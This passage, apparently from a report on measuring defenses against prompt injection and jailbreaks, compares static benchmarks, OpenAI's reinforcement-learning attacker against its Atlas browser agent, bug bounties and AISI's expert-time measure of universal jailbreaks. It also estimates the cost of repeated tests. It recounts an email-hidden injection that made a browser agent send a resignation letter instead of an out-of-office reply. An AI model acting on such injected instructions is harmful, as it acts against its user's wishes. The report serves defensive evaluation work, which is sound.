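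Running the same programs on every version makes it easier to track progress, but each test still measures the model at only one point in time. The evaluators also test the model without the additional protections in Google's products, so the results don't estimate how often an attack on the finished product would succeed.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a faster cycle for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker proposes an injection, then a simulator runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise the injection several times before its final attempt.

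One injection, hidden in an email, made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the agent on newly found attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users. This attacker can see the agent's reasoning, an advantage over outsiders that helps it find weaknesses early. But OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much the update helped. Wallace and colleagues later published a success rate for GPT-5.6.

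Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report weaknesses, come closer to a live test because participants can react to each update. However, the number of reports doesn't give an attack success rate, since ten reports could come from 20 attempts or 20,000. A month without reports could mean the defense improved or participants lost interest. Organizers could make the results more useful by recording failed attempts and hours worked.

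The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the attacker's effort in expert time. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The testers looked for universal jailbreaks for biological misuse, meaning jailbreaks that work across a range of malicious requests. They needed ten minutes for the first system and more than seven hours for the second, about 40 times as long.

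The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, while the other required a new jailbreak, so the comparison reflects both the strength of the safeguards and what attackers already knew. The two systems date from 2024 and 2025. AISI found that other systems and other kinds of request were much easier to attack, and it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested by then.

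The time experts need to find a jailbreak would be a good measure of a learning defense if they kept testing after the first success. After developers fixed the first jailbreak, the time experts needed to find a second would show whether the fix covered more than one attack.

### Cost and comparison

Repeating a static stream can be fairly cheap. Weng and colleagues spent $272 on model calls for their main experiments, which covered about 24,000 tasks across all the defenses and models they compared, or roughly one cent per task. Running the tasks in twenty different orders would have cost about $5,400. They chose inexpensive models, and a leading model could cost far more.

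The live attack in the worked plan allows up to 200,000 tries per copy of the agent (20 memories × 20 goals × 500 tries). At one cent per try, that is about $2,000 per copy, plus the cost of the attacker's own model. Human testing is harder to repeat because twenty searches as long as AISI's second one would take more than 140 hours of expert time, and the testers would carry what they learned from each search into the next.

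Evaluators also can't rerun a live test identically for a second defense. The attacker's second message depends on the first reply, so the two defenses will soon face different attacks. Evaluators can keep the goals, budgets, feedback, starting prompts and attack program the same for both, and compare averages over many runs. With human attackers, they can randomly assign each person to one defense, or have everyone attack both, with half starting on each.

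Later researchers will also need the saved memories, the update code and the exact version of the attacking model. If a company withdraws that model, nobody can run the same test on a new defense. Evaluators would then have to retest the old defense with a new attacker, which is possible only if they kept a working copy of the defense.
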